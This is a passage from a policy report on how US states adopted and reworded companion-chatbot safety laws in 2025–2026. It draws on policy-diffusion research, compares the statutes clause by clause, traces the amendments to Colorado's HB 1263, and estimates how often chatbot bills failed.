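P(i, t) is the probability that state *i* adopts in year *t*. The *x* terms are the state's own traits, such as its income or whether it elects a governor that year, and N is the number of neighbouring states that already have the policy. The researchers estimate *a*, the *b* terms and *c* from past adoptions. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

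Berry and Berry applied the formula to state lotteries in the 48 contiguous states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first one, to 1986. By then 27 states had lotteries. A state adopted a lottery in 3.1% of the 857 state-years (one state in one year) in the main analysis.

States were much more likely to adopt a lottery when more of their neighbours had one. For a state with poor finances, average income and average membership of fundamentalist churches, in a year when it elects a governor, the sum inside the brackets is about −2.03 if no neighbour has a lottery. Φ converts that to a 2.1% chance of adoption. Each neighbour with a lottery adds 0.25 to the sum, so with six such neighbours the sum is −0.53 and the chance is 30%.

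States were also most likely to adopt lotteries in years with an election for governor and least likely in the year after one, presumably because politicians wanted credit for a popular policy. States with divided control adopted more readily than states where a single party held the governorship and both chambers, the opposite of what Berry and Berry expected.

### Ten adoptions out of 48 chances

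At the end of 2025, two states had companion chatbot laws and 48 could still adopt one. Ten of those 48 did so by September 2026, a rate of 21%. The second laws that New York and California passed in the autumn do not change this rate, because the method counts only a state's first adoption.

The rate could still rise before the end of the year. Pennsylvania's House passed a bill on AI companions in September, over a senior Republican's objection that it was invasive (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026). In Michigan, parents and legislators were still urging the state House in October to pass a package that covers chatbots and social media feeds (Dwyer, *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds*, 2026). If both states enacted laws by December, the rate would rise to 12 of 48, or 25%.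 Leaving out Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, whose legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd years, also raises the current rate slightly, to 10 of 44, or 23%.

The 21% rate for chatbot laws is nearly seven times the lottery's 3.1%, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the lottery figure is an average over 23 years, including many in which no state acted. In 1986, the lottery's peak year, five of the 26 states without a lottery adopted one, or 19%. The chatbot rate averaged over 2025 and 2026 is 12%, or 12 adoptions in 98 state-years.

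The burst of companion chatbot laws came early, with twelve states adopting them in about 14 months, from New York's in May 2025 to Hawaii's in July 2026. Lotteries took eleven years to reach their twelfth state, in 1975. Walker found that policies that spread between 1930 and 1966 took an average of 18.4 years to reach their first twenty states.

If the 21% rate held through 2027, about eight of the remaining 38 states would adopt, for a total of 20. This is more an illustration than a forecast, because adoptions often follow an S-shaped curve (slow, then fast, then slow again as only reluctant states remain), and two years of data cannot show where the chatbot laws are on that curve.

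### What the ten new adopters have in common

Ten adoptions are far too few to estimate a formula like Berry and Berry's, which has seven or eight unknowns. A cruder test is to split the 48 states by one trait at a time and compare adoption rates. The table uses Berry and Berry's list of neighbouring states and rankings based on Walker's scores.

| Trait | Adopted in 2026, states with the trait | Adopted in 2026, states without it |
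|---|---|---|
| Borders New York or California | 2 of 8 (25%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Among Walker's 15 quickest states | 5 of 13 (38%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers | 6 of 14 (43%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Elects a governor in 2026 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

Of the eight states that border one of the first two adopters, only Connecticut and Oregon have followed. One more adoption, such as the Arizona bill that Governor Hobbs vetoed, would have raised the neighbours' rate from 25% to 38%, so the data cannot rule out a moderate effect of sharing a border. There is less reason to expect this effect than with lotteries, since people can cross a state line to buy a ticket but a chatbot works the same on both sides.

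Several adopting states share borders, but they could hardly have copied a neighbour's finished law because they were handling their bills at the same time. Washington, Oregon and Idaho adjoin one another, and Nebraska borders both Iowa and Colorado. Idaho is the clearest case, because its law belongs to the same company-backed family as those of Nebraska and Georgia, neither of which it borders.

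Walker's ranking of states by past policy leadership is more than half a century old but still identifies likely adopters, with notable exceptions. Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois, all in his top 15, had no companion chatbot law by September, while Georgia, ranked 37th, had one.

Both parties have shown interest in regulating chatbots. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that Democrats had introduced 53% of the 98 chatbot bills it was tracking and Republicans 46%. Democrats were somewhat more active than their share of seats would suggest, since Republicans hold most state legislative seats. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) also found bipartisan interest, based on the year's first four laws, which two Democratic and two Republican states enacted.

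Enactment was less evenly split between the parties than sponsorship. Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in eight of the twelve states that now have laws. Republicans controlled the other four, counting Nebraska, whose legislature is officially nonpartisan. Of the ten laws passed in 2026, the tracker by Gluck and Fryc lists five with Democratic lead sponsors, two with Republican ones and three with committees. This count understates the Democrats' role, because one of the two Republicans, Nebraska's Senator Jacobson, sponsored the farm data bill to which the chatbot text was added. Eliot Bostar, a Democrat, introduced that text.

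The gap between the parties is partly luck. The same tracker shows that chatbot bills in Republican-controlled Oklahoma and Utah passed one chamber and then stalled, with Utah's falling three votes short. If both states had enacted laws, the adoption rate among the 23 Republican-controlled states would have been 26% instead of 17%.

None of the eleven states with divided control has adopted a companion chatbot law. Among them, Arizona came closest, and bills in Michigan and Pennsylvania were still pending in the autumn. Berry and Berry originally expected this pattern for lotteries but found the reverse. A party that holds every branch can settle the details of a bill without bargaining with its rivals.

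**Elections.** All of the ten new adopters except Washington elect a governor in 2026. As with lotteries, politicians may gain more from passing a popular measure just before an election. The adoption rate was 26% in states with an election and 7% in those without, but this difference could easily be chance. It would be much smaller if two more of the 14 states without an election had acted.

All five new adopters in Walker's top 15 were under Democratic control, so the table cannot show whether they acted because they usually adopt policies early or because Democrats ran them.

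**Staff and session length.** New York and California have full-time legislatures with large staffs, which helps explain why they wrote the first laws. Staffing and session length predict later adoption poorly. Idaho, Georgia and Rhode Island adopted laws with part-time legislatures, while the full-time legislatures in Michigan and Pennsylvania had not finished passing theirs by the autumn.

Session length is no better at predicting which states adopt. Earlier researchers expected states with longer and more frequent sessions to innovate more, according to the review in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018). Yet Oregon passed its law in a session that can last at most 35 days, and Washington in one of 60 days. Writing a law from scratch is hard in a short session, but adapting an existing one is much easier. A tight deadline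 may even help a bill that few people oppose, because leaders have to choose quickly.

### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

Traits show who adopts. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), asked how one government's choice affects another's. They studied anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms:

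- learning, when a government adopts a policy because it worked elsewhere
- competition, when it adopts or avoids a policy to keep from losing business or residents to others
- imitation, when it copies a government it wants to resemble, whether or not the policy worked
- coercion, when another government pushes it, for example through a mandate or the threat of lost funds

Imitation faded faster than the other effects. Larger cities were better at learning, worried less about competition and imitated less.

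**Learning.** Legislatures had almost no chance to learn from other states' results whether reminders or crisis referrals help teenagers. When Representative Callan filed Washington's bill on 31 December 2025, New York's law had been in force for eight weeks and California's was to take effect the next day. Tobey and colleagues noted that only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026.

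Legislators could still learn about politics. That makes a bill easier to pass but no more likely to protect anyone. By January 2026 they knew that Governor Newsom would sign a bill based on disclosure and crisis protocols and veto one that might bar minors from the chatbots. They also knew which clauses companies would fight.

Better information will come slowly. On 11 August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules explaining how the office would judge whether an operator had taken "technically feasible" or "reasonable" measures. The factors include how effective the available safeguards are and how well the operator tests, monitors and corrects its product. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence regulators and courts in states with similar wording. Sponsors in other states could learn from the rules what these vague phrases mean in practice, but not how children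 fare.

**Competition.** Walker pointed out that states sometimes hesitate to regulate an industry for fear that it will move away. Chatbot laws give companies little reason to move, because an operator must obey the law of any state where it serves users, wherever its offices are. California, home to OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies, had more to lose than any other state and was still the second to act. Competition between states therefore explains little about the spread of these laws. Companies' wish for uniform rules is a separate pressure that works through lobbying.

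Most of the evidence fits imitation best. Later adopters took up disclosures and crisis protocols from two prominent states, New York and California, without proof that either measure works. If Shipan and Volden's finding about cities also holds for states, the effect should fade within a few years, and after that states will adopt for other reasons or not at all. The second laws in New York and California complicate this prediction because each gives other states something new to imitate.

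Imitation does not explain the spread of the company-backed text, however. Neither New York nor California had enacted it when Idaho's legislators took it up, so they had no famous state to emulate. Somebody had to bring the text from one state to another. Connor and Clauset call lobbyists, think tanks and nonprofits that work across state lines "go-betweens." The four mechanisms largely omit them because each describes a relation between governments.

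**Coercion.** No federal law required states to regulate chatbots or paid them to do so. Federal pressure was mostly against state AI laws, but President Trump's order of December 2025 made an exception for child safety. MultiState argues that this exception cleared the way for both Republican and Democratic states. The exception may well have steered legislators who wanted to act on AI towards chatbots, but that is a weaker influence than coercion.

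### When legislators use ready-made bills

ALEC is a conservative go-between that supplies legislators with model bills. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) found that both conservative legislators and those who lacked the time, staff and expertise to develop their own bills relied on ALEC's texts.

Among the states that adopted chatbot laws, Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia fit this account well. They have Republican governors and legislatures that meet for only a few months, and they enacted versions of the text that companies support. Hawaii took up the same text but replaced much of it after its attorney general's office and consumer protection office examined the draft line by line. Colorado fits less well because Democrats control the state and its legislators amended the bill heavily, though they kept much of the company-backed structure.

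Legislators who lack staff do not accept all ready-made bill text. Sponsors in Kansas, Vermont and South Carolina, whose legislatures are also part-time, introduced the People-First bill, and it failed in all three. The bill may have been as easy to copy as the company-backed one, but its opponents could threaten a fight over strict liability and advertising, which a sponsor has little time to win in a short session.

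ALEC is also an imperfect comparison because its members include legislators, who meet through it and can vouch for a bill to colleagues. Google and the trade groups depend on lobbyists and individual sponsors, so researchers would need to know which sponsors received a draft before they could test Hertel-Fernandez's account on chatbot bills.

### Policies that never spread

Nearly all of these findings come from studies of policies that spread widely. Walker chose only policies that at least 20 legislatures had enacted, and Berry and Berry chose one that had reached 27 states. These samples cannot show why some policies never spread beyond the first state to enact them, because they include no such policies. They also make wide adoption seem more typical than it is. If Walker had included policies that stopped at two or three states, the typical policy would have appeared to spread much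 more slowly.

Studying companion chatbot laws because twelve states have them repeats the problem. Frontier AI safety laws are a useful check because they started from the same place but have spread much more slowly.

| | Companion chatbot laws | Frontier AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| States with a law at the end of 2025 | New York, California | California, New York |
| New adopters by September 2026 | 10 | 1 (2 with Connecticut) |
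| Adoption rate in 2026 | 21% | 2% (4%) |

The same two states adopted first, so their prestige cannot explain the gap. Connor and Clauset found something similar in a larger sample. They took 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which later became national, and tried to predict which would do so from 40 traits, including the wealth, ideology and legislative professionalism of the early adopters. Their model was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing that a policy would stay at state level. Traits that help to predict which states adopt a policy are apparently of little use in predicting which policies become national.

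Event history analysis improves on studies of adopters alone by including states that have not passed a law, but it codes every year without a law as zero. Arizona, Maryland and Texas are all coded zero for 2026, although Arizona's governor vetoed a bill the legislature had passed, several bills died in Maryland's legislature, and Texas held no regular session. Researchers who study winnowing, the way legislatures pick a few bills and let the rest lapse, avoid this problem by counting introduced bills instead of laws.

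Walker treated all adoptions as equal, even though he knew that Oklahoma had created a civil rights commission and given it only $2,500 to operate. By the same rule, Connecticut and Nebraska each count as one adopter. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could foresee that it is capable of certain harms. Nebraska mostly requires reasonable measures and exempts chatbots built into other services.

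## How the text changes from state to state

A company could lawfully offer a 15-year-old in Nebraska a chatbot that it would have to keep from a 15-year-old in Connecticut. Legislators who borrow a law edit its definitions, numbers and verbs. Some edits change little, but others determine who has to comply.

### The laws clause by clause

The table covers the first companion chatbot law in each of the twelve states, so it leaves out the stricter laws that California and New York passed in autumn 2026. The reminder intervals come from Gluck and Fryc's tracker, and most of the other entries come from Tobey and colleagues and MultiState. "Companions" means chatbots that sustain a relationship with the user, and "any chatbot" means any public system that simulates human conversation, except those the law exempts.

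| State | Covers | Reminders during a long chat | Crisis protocol | Duties to minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Companions | Every 3 hours | Suicide, self-harm | None |
| California | Companions | Every 3 hours, minors only | Suicide, self-harm | Reasonable measures |
| Washington | Companions | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Also eating disorders | Reasonable measures; limits on manipulation |
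| Oregon | Companions | Every 3 hours, minors only | Suicide, self-harm; further steps if the user persists | Reasonable measures |
| Idaho | Any chatbot | Every 3 hours, minors only | Suicidal thoughts | Reasonable measures |
| Nebraska | Any chatbot | Every 3 hours, minors only | Suicide, self-harm | Reasonable measures |
| Colorado | Any chatbot | Every 3 hours | Suicide, self-harm; escalation in severe cases | Technically feasible measures; age estimation |
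| Georgia | Companions | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Also eating disorders; escalation in severe cases | Reasonable measures; some age estimation |
| Iowa | Any chatbot | Every 3 hours | Suicide, self-harm | Reasonable measures |
| Rhode Island | Companions | Every 3 hours | Also violence to others | None |
| Connecticut | Any chatbot | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Also violence to others | Ban where harm is foreseeable |
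| Hawaii | Companions | Hourly, minors only | Suicide, self-harm | Reasonable measures |

Sources disagree about Georgia. MultiState lists it among the states with a three-hour reminder for everyone, while the tracker lists an hourly reminder for minors.

Eleven of the laws exempt business bots or other narrow tools. Only Hawaii's does not, and a House committee there had deleted every exemption from the bill. Georgia requires operators to estimate ages only where that is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach features that can generate sexual content, while Colorado's age-estimation duty has no such limit.

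The states also differ on who can enforce the law. New York, Nebraska and Colorado leave enforcement to the attorney general, while California, Oregon and Washington let users sue as well.

### Capability, behaviour, intent

The Future of Privacy Forum found three ways of defining a companion chatbot in the bills. A capability definition, like California's, depends on what the system can do. A behaviour definition, like New York's, depends on how the system behaves in conversation. An intent definition, from the proposed federal GUARD Act, depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the product to simulate a relationship.

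A language tutor chatbot might remember a student's mistakes, chat about the weekend for practice and sometimes ask whether the student feels discouraged. California's definition plausibly covers it, because the tutor gives human-like responses and could sustain a relationship. New York's probably doesn't, because the tutor keeps returning to grammar rather than the student's private life. An intent definition would exclude it as long as the company advertised it only for learning languages. The weakness of intent definitions is that a company can avoid the law by rewriting its advertisements, however people use the product.

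The definitions in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska don't require a relationship between the chatbot and the user. (Eichen and Leong put only four states in this group and leave out Connecticut.) A Spanish tutoring chatbot simulates conversation, so it is covered unless an exemption applies. The most likely exemption is the one for tools limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", but it is unclear whether a chat in Spanish about the weekend qualifies. Because the definitions are so wide, the exemptions largely determine which products are covered, and companies have good reason to focus their lobbying on them.

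Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, sorted the bills pending in February by type. Comparing their chart with the laws that passed gives a lopsided result:

- Ten bills from outside California used its capability definition, and none of them became a companion chatbot law.
- Several states had bills with New York's behaviour definition, and only Washington's passed.
- No bill with an intent definition passed.
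- Four bills combined a broad, public-facing definition with a long list of exemptions, and three of them (in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska) reached the governor.

Arizona's governor then vetoed that state's bill, and Hawaii's legislators replaced the definition before they finished their bill. The definition is also unlikely to be why these bills did well, because they were the ones companies backed and so met less resistance.

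Washington's legislators seem to have changed templates partway. In October 2025 WaTech (2025), the state's technology agency, presented a slide with the definition from California's vetoed AB 1064, which has the same three conditions as New York's. Gluck and Fryc's February chart still lists HB 2225 in the New York group. But the law the governor signed in March has California's phrases about "adaptive, human-like responses" and a relationship sustained "across multiple interactions". A researcher who compared only the final laws would miss the first template.

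Omitting a single word can also change what a bill covers. Most bills of the New York type count unprompted questions only if they are about emotions. The Virginia and Tennessee versions didn't have that limit, so "Ready for your next lesson?" might have counted.

### Four common edits

The reminder clause is the easiest to edit because it contains a number. Connecticut, like Washington, changed the interval to one hour for minors. A teenager who talks to a bot for two and a half hours would see two reminders after the start in Washington but none in Idaho, where the interval is three hours. An Oklahoma bill that stalled, SB 1521, would have required a reminder every 30 minutes for minors.

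Georgia and Washington extended the crisis protocol to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extended it to violence against others. The violence requirement is harder to carry out, because a suicide hotline is poorly suited to a boy who says he wants to hurt a classmate. Oregon's law goes further on suicide itself. It requires operators to use "clinical best practices" to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps talking about suicide after it has given them a hotline number. Most of the other laws don't address that moment, which is probably the most important one.

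Oregon also lets users sue for damages, which New York's 2025 law does not. Oregon's SB 1546 sets damages at $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the same sum as in California. If a court treated each missed reminder as a violation, an operator that failed to send one reminder to each of 5,000 Oregon teenagers would owe $5 million.

Connecticut changes the text the most. Most states tell an operator to take reasonable measures against certain outputs, so a company can comply even if those measures fail. Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" listed harmful interactions. The list, which Tobey and colleagues note is longer than in other states, includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. The wording is close to that of AB 1064, the California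 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, so how far the ban reaches depends heavily on how courts read "reasonably".

### One app and one 15-year-old in three states

Suppose a start-up runs a stand-alone companion app, and a 15-year-old user has given it her real age. One evening she chats with the bot for three and a half hours and mentions that she has stopped eating. The bot tells her that it misses her when she is away and that a virtual gift would show she cares.

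**Nebraska.** The operator must give her one reminder during the chat or keep a permanent notice on the screen. The law's crisis clause covers suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and the operator could argue that not eating is neither. The operator must also take reasonable measures against statements that would make her think the bot is human, which may include "I miss you". Nothing in the minors' rules clearly forbids the bot from asking for the gift. She gets tools to manage her own settings, but her parents don't, because parents get them only for children under 13. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules.

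**Washington.** She gets three reminders, and her remark about food should trigger a referral. The law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, which include building romantic bonds and soliciting gifts or purchases by presenting them as necessary to keep the relationship going (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Her family can sue under the consumer protection act, but they would recover the price of the gift more easily than damages for her distress.

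**Connecticut.** She would also get three reminders, but the operator may not offer her the app if it could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of one of the listed interactions.

An operator could meet both Nebraska's and Washington's requirements with one product built for Washington. But in Connecticut, extra reminders or referrals would not make a forbidden product lawful, so the cheapest way to comply there may be to turn away everyone under 18.

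### Colorado's HB 1263, from introduction to signature

As introduced on 19 February 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) closely resembled Nebraska's LB 1185, with almost the same definition and the same six exemptions. Days after Representative Sean Camacho introduced it, no organisation had registered to lobby against it, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

| Clause | As introduced | After the House | After the Senate |
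|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | All users | All users |
| Measures against sexual content for minors | Reasonable | Technically feasible | Technically feasible, plus a duty to end the conversation |
| Age | Operator knows or is reasonably certain | Adds a duty to estimate age | Estimated age counts as knowledge |
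| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to refer the user | Referral, plus escalation in severe cases | Same |
| Penalty per violation | $1,000 | $5,000, counting every output | Sources conflict |

A House committee made the first changes on 26 March, adding exemptions for chatbots in video games and theme parks and replacing "minor users" with "minor account holders". Parents and the advocacy group Blue Rising objected that a child using an adult's account would lose all protection, according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn't do enough to protect kids* (2026). The version the House passed in April addressed this objection by protecting both account holders and users.

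They also objected to the phrase "reasonable measures", which Blue Rising's Antonia Merzon said would let operators decide for themselves what to do. The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* (2026) reported that Republican Brandi Bradley made a similar point about undefined standards on the House floor, and that the bill's co-sponsor, Javier Mabrey, answered that an amendment would replace the phrase with "technically feasible". Camacho's amendment, *HB1263_L.008* (2026), made that change in the clause on sexual content. The sponsors meant the change to raise the standard, but "technically feasible" became the phrase that Cynthia Montoya fought hardest.

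The source of the exemptions is less clear. A second Camacho amendment, *HB1263_L.005* (2026), exempted health-care organisations and some school tools. The state hospital association had asked for changes in March, so it probably prompted the health-care exemption. The bankers' association had also asked for changes, which may explain why by April the bill no longer barred chatbots from posing as accountants or financial planners. Both links are guesses, because the Colorado General Assembly's hearing record lists the witnesses but not the clauses they wanted changed.

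Republicans lost every amendment they offered on the Colorado House floor. Bradley's *HB1263_L.011* (2026) would have banned "grooming behavior", defined as building a minor's trust to increase dependence, for example by encouraging secrecy. Another would have barred chatbots from urging minors to keep things from their parents. An attempt to revive it, in the *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2026), failed 23 to 40. Six weeks later, New York's legislature put a ban on encouraging secrecy into its second law. The Colorado bill did include part of Bradley's idea, since the House text covers responses that simulate "isolation from real-world supports".

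The Senate sponsors handed out two amendments when they presented the bill to committee on 5 May, before any witness had spoken, so whatever persuaded them had happened earlier and in private. *HB1263_L.019* (2026) restored a narrow version of the exemption for embedded features, which had dropped out in the House. *HB1263_L.020* (2026) did the most for children. It removed the "reasonable certainty" test, treated an estimated age as knowledge of a user's age, and barred operators from wilfully disregarding clear evidence that a user is a minor. It also replaced "a sexual innuendo" with "companionship" in the list of things a chatbot should not simulate with a minor. Taken literally, this means a companion app should not act as a companion to anyone under 18, a step that California's legislators declined to take in Adam's Law.

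On 8 May the full Senate adopted four more amendments, including Kyle Mullica's on ending sexual conversations, and rejected one. The House accepted the Senate's version on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). Polis probably influenced the text before it reached him. Mabrey had hinted in March that a stronger bill might face a veto, and said he hoped to return to the subject under a governor "less hesitant to take on regulating Big Tech".

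In Denver7's *Colorado parents and advocates say the AI chatbot bill doesn't do enough* (2026), Dawn Reinfeld of Blue Rising said that technology companies had been allowed to write a bill to regulate themselves, while Healthier Colorado, the act's main supporter, said the industry had not written it. The drafts partly support both claims. The first draft is recognisably the company-backed text, but most of the later changes to operators' duties made it stricter. Legislators also dropped a clause, found in the company-backed Nebraska text, that shielded the developers of underlying models.

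Healthier Colorado, which supported the bill, gave the penalty as $1,000 when the bill passed but $20,000 in its signing-day release, *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026). The higher figure would make sense if senators had removed the bill's own penalty and left the general one in the state's consumer protection act. The attorney general gets no new money to collect the penalty, since Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) assumes his department can do the work within its existing budget. His proposed rules on the law's vaguer phrases would take effect on 1 January 2027, the day the operators' duties begin.

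### What reinvention research predicts

In *Innovation and Reinvention in State Policymaking* (1991), Henry Glick and Scott Hays argued for studying how policies change as they spread. Earlier diffusion research had recorded when a state adopted a policy, but not its content. Glick and Hays studied living will laws, which let people refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance, and found that the content kept changing as the laws spread. California's 1976 law was restrictive, and later adopters tended to give patients more freedom. Early adopters also amended their own laws.

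Chatbot laws fit this pattern fairly well, and on a much faster schedule. Nine of the ten states that adopted laws in 2026 have rules for minors that New York's first law lacks, and most go further than California's. The exception, Rhode Island, added violence to the crisis protocol but has no special duties to minors. New York and California both followed their first laws with stricter ones within about 18 months. Later laws are longer but not always stricter. Nebraska's and Idaho's fit the pattern only in part, because they regulate more products and more kinds of output than California's SB 243 but drop the right to sue.

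In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray compared the texts of state laws. They found that less professional legislatures, those with short sessions, low pay and few staff, copied more wording from earlier adopters than legislatures with more resources did.

Idaho closely fits the idea that legislatures with less time and legal help copy more. Its legislature is part-time, and its crisis clause is nearly identical to Nebraska's. Hawaii and Colorado, where legislators had more time and more help from state lawyers, rewrote much of the text they started with. Georgia fits less well, because its legislature is also part-time but its law covers age estimation, eating disorders and escalation, and has no exemption for embedded features. Its drafters may have borrowed from several places at once. Software that compares a law with one template at a time would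 rate a law assembled from three templates as original, even if nobody in the state had written a new clause.

Ten adopters are too few to settle the question, and the result also depends on when a researcher compares the texts. Colorado's bill would have counted as a near copy in February and a substantial rewrite by May. Much of the rewriting came from bargaining with parents, hospitals, opponents and a governor who might veto. Professional staff make it easier to write the results of that bargaining into a bill, but somebody has to object first, and in Nebraska almost nobody did.

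## Where bills die inside legislatures

Most of the chatbot bills that state legislators introduced in 2026 died before either chamber voted on them. Those that passed one chamber had close to even odds of becoming law.

### The funnel in 2026

Gluck and Fryc count nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in the latest edition of their tracker, but individually list only those that passed at least one chamber. The table compares that total with the individual bills as they stood in late August. It leaves out federal bills and laws from 2025 and, like the tracker, treats California's parallel SB 1119 and AB 2023 as one bill.

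| Stage | Bills | Share of 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 126 | 100% |
| Passed at least one chamber | 27 | 21% |
| Passed both chambers | 14 | 11% |
| Signed by the governor | 11 | 9% |

Of the 27 bills that passed a chamber, eight had stopped there and five were still moving. Two awaited a governor's decision, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one. California's SB 1119 and New York's S 9051 became law in the autumn, bringing the number signed to at least 13, or 10%.

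Most of the bills, 99 of 126 (79%), had not passed a chamber. Of the 27 that had, 13 (48%) became law by the end of October. Passing one chamber is therefore a much better sign of a bill's prospects than being introduced.

The list omits Florida's SB 482, which passed the state Senate, and two Tennessee bills that passed both chambers after legislators turned them into studies. Gluck and Fryc include only bills that explicitly define or target chatbots. They may have left out SB 482 because it also dealt with schools, political advertisements and government contracts.

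### Ten states, 98 bills

Ten states passed their first companion chatbot law in 2026. In March the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Ten adoptions equal about 10% of those bills and about 29% of those states. The rate is higher for states because legislators had introduced an average of 2.9 bills per state, and a state usually needs only one law. If each of the 34 states had passed one bill, 65% of the bills would still have failed.

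Both rates fall as the number of bills grows. *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Baker Botts, found 78 bills in 27 states in the first weeks of the year.

| Count | Bills | States | Ten adoptions per bill | Ten adoptions per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 (Baker Botts) | 78 | 27 | 13% | 37% |
| March (Future of Privacy Forum) | 98 | 34 | 10% | 29% |
| Latest (Gluck and Fryc) | 126 | 37 | 8% | 27% |

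The ten adoptions and the 98 bills do not match exactly because some bills were introduced after March and others became chatbot bills late. Nebraska's LB 525 covered only farm data until 24 March, so a count made earlier that month would have missed it, though it became law, and included LB 1185, which lapsed. The funnel shows eleven signatures but ten new states because New York, which already had a companion chatbot law, put more chatbot provisions in its budget.

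Mental health bills also complicate the comparison, because only about half of the 98 bills focused on companion chatbots and many of the others dealt with chatbots that offer therapy. A rate of 20%, or ten adoptions out of 49 bills, overstates how often companion chatbot bills passed, because five of the ten new laws cover chatbots in general and some of those probably began in the other half. Tennessee enacted a law that forbids chatbots to pose as qualified mental health professionals, which counts as a successful chatbot bill but not as a companion chatbot law.

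Duplicate bills make failure look more common than it is. Washington legislators introduced the same policy in both chambers and enacted one of the two bills, which counts as a 50% failure rate. Sponsors introduced the People-First bill in both chambers in Kansas, Maryland and South Carolina, so three defeats count as six. Of the eight bills that stopped after one chamber, three came from states that enacted another chatbot bill the same year: California's AB 1988, Hawaii's HB 1782 and Washington's SB 5984.

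### How much failure is ordinary

Most state bills fail, whatever their subject. In *2026 State Session Recap Report*, written for the legislative data company FiscalNote, Van Erven (2026) found that the median state had enacted 19.5% of the bills introduced there by 17 August. LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020) put the average at about 20% per two-year cycle. Quorum's *State Legislatures Vs. Congress* (2016, updated February 2026) gives a ten-year average of 25.84% for the states and about 5.5% for Congress.

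Between 8 and 10% of chatbot bills passed, about half the rate for the typical state bill. Legislators file duplicate bills on every subject, so duplicates explain this gap only if they are more common among chatbot bills than among others. That is plausible, since three or more bills per state is a lot for such a narrow topic.

The general passage rate also includes many routine bills that nobody opposes. FiscalNote quoted an analyst, Valdez, who estimated that perhaps 100 bills a year involve the big policy debates, and that those are more likely to fail. AI bills are a better comparison. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills on private companies' use of AI in 2025 and found that about 9% passed. Chatbot bills in 2026 passed at about the same rate.

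The share of bills enacted also varies widely by state, from 1.1% in Minnesota to 69.7% in Colorado in Van Erven's figures, excluding Arkansas, which held only a budget session. Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had each enacted fewer than 5% of their bills. None of the six has a companion chatbot law, though four were still meeting in August. Their low enactment rates may help explain why Massachusetts and New Jersey, which adopted policies early in Walker's study, have not passed one.

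A state's overall rate of enacting bills is a poor guide to whether it adopted a chatbot law. Of the ten new adopters, five had enactment rates above the median (Colorado, Oregon, Idaho, Georgia and Nebraska), Rhode Island was at the median, and four were below it. Iowa enacted only 9.1% of its bills but still passed one on chatbots, while Louisiana, Maryland, Utah and Virginia each enacted more than 40% of theirs and did not.

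Krutz's *Issues and Institutions* (2005) studies this winnowing of bills in Congress, where committees ignore the vast majority of proposals. It starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information rely on shortcuts. Legislators cannot study thousands of bills, so they look for cues, such as who sponsors a bill and how the subject is faring. Governor Ferguson's request for Washington's HB 2225 was an unusually strong cue, and it helps explain why the bill got floor time on the last day before the House cutoff, when many other bills did not.

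### A committee that never voted

Florida's SB 1344 is typical of bills that fail early in the legislative process. It would have required users of companion chatbots to create accounts and operators to verify users' ages. The bill died in the Senate's Commerce and Tourism Committee on 13 March 2026, the last day of the regular session, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1344* (2026). The record does not include a reason.

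The most likely explanation is that the committee preferred another bill. On 21 January it had voted 10 to 0 to approve SB 482, which also regulated companion chatbots and had the governor's support. A committee that has already sent one bill forward has little reason to hold a hearing on a similar one.

### Washington's spare bill

Washington's SB 5984, the Senate companion to HB 2225, passed the Senate and a House committee. It went to the House Rules Committee on 25 February and stayed there until the session ended (FastDemocracy, *SB 5984*, 2026).

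By then the House version, HB 2225, had passed both chambers. In his written testimony to the House committee, *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, Pincus noted that the Senate committee was voting on HB 2225 while the House committee was hearing SB 5984. He presumed that leaders were keeping both bills alive so that either chamber could act, "just in case floor time gets congested (as it always does)". SB 5984 was probably a backup, and it lapsed because it was no longer needed.

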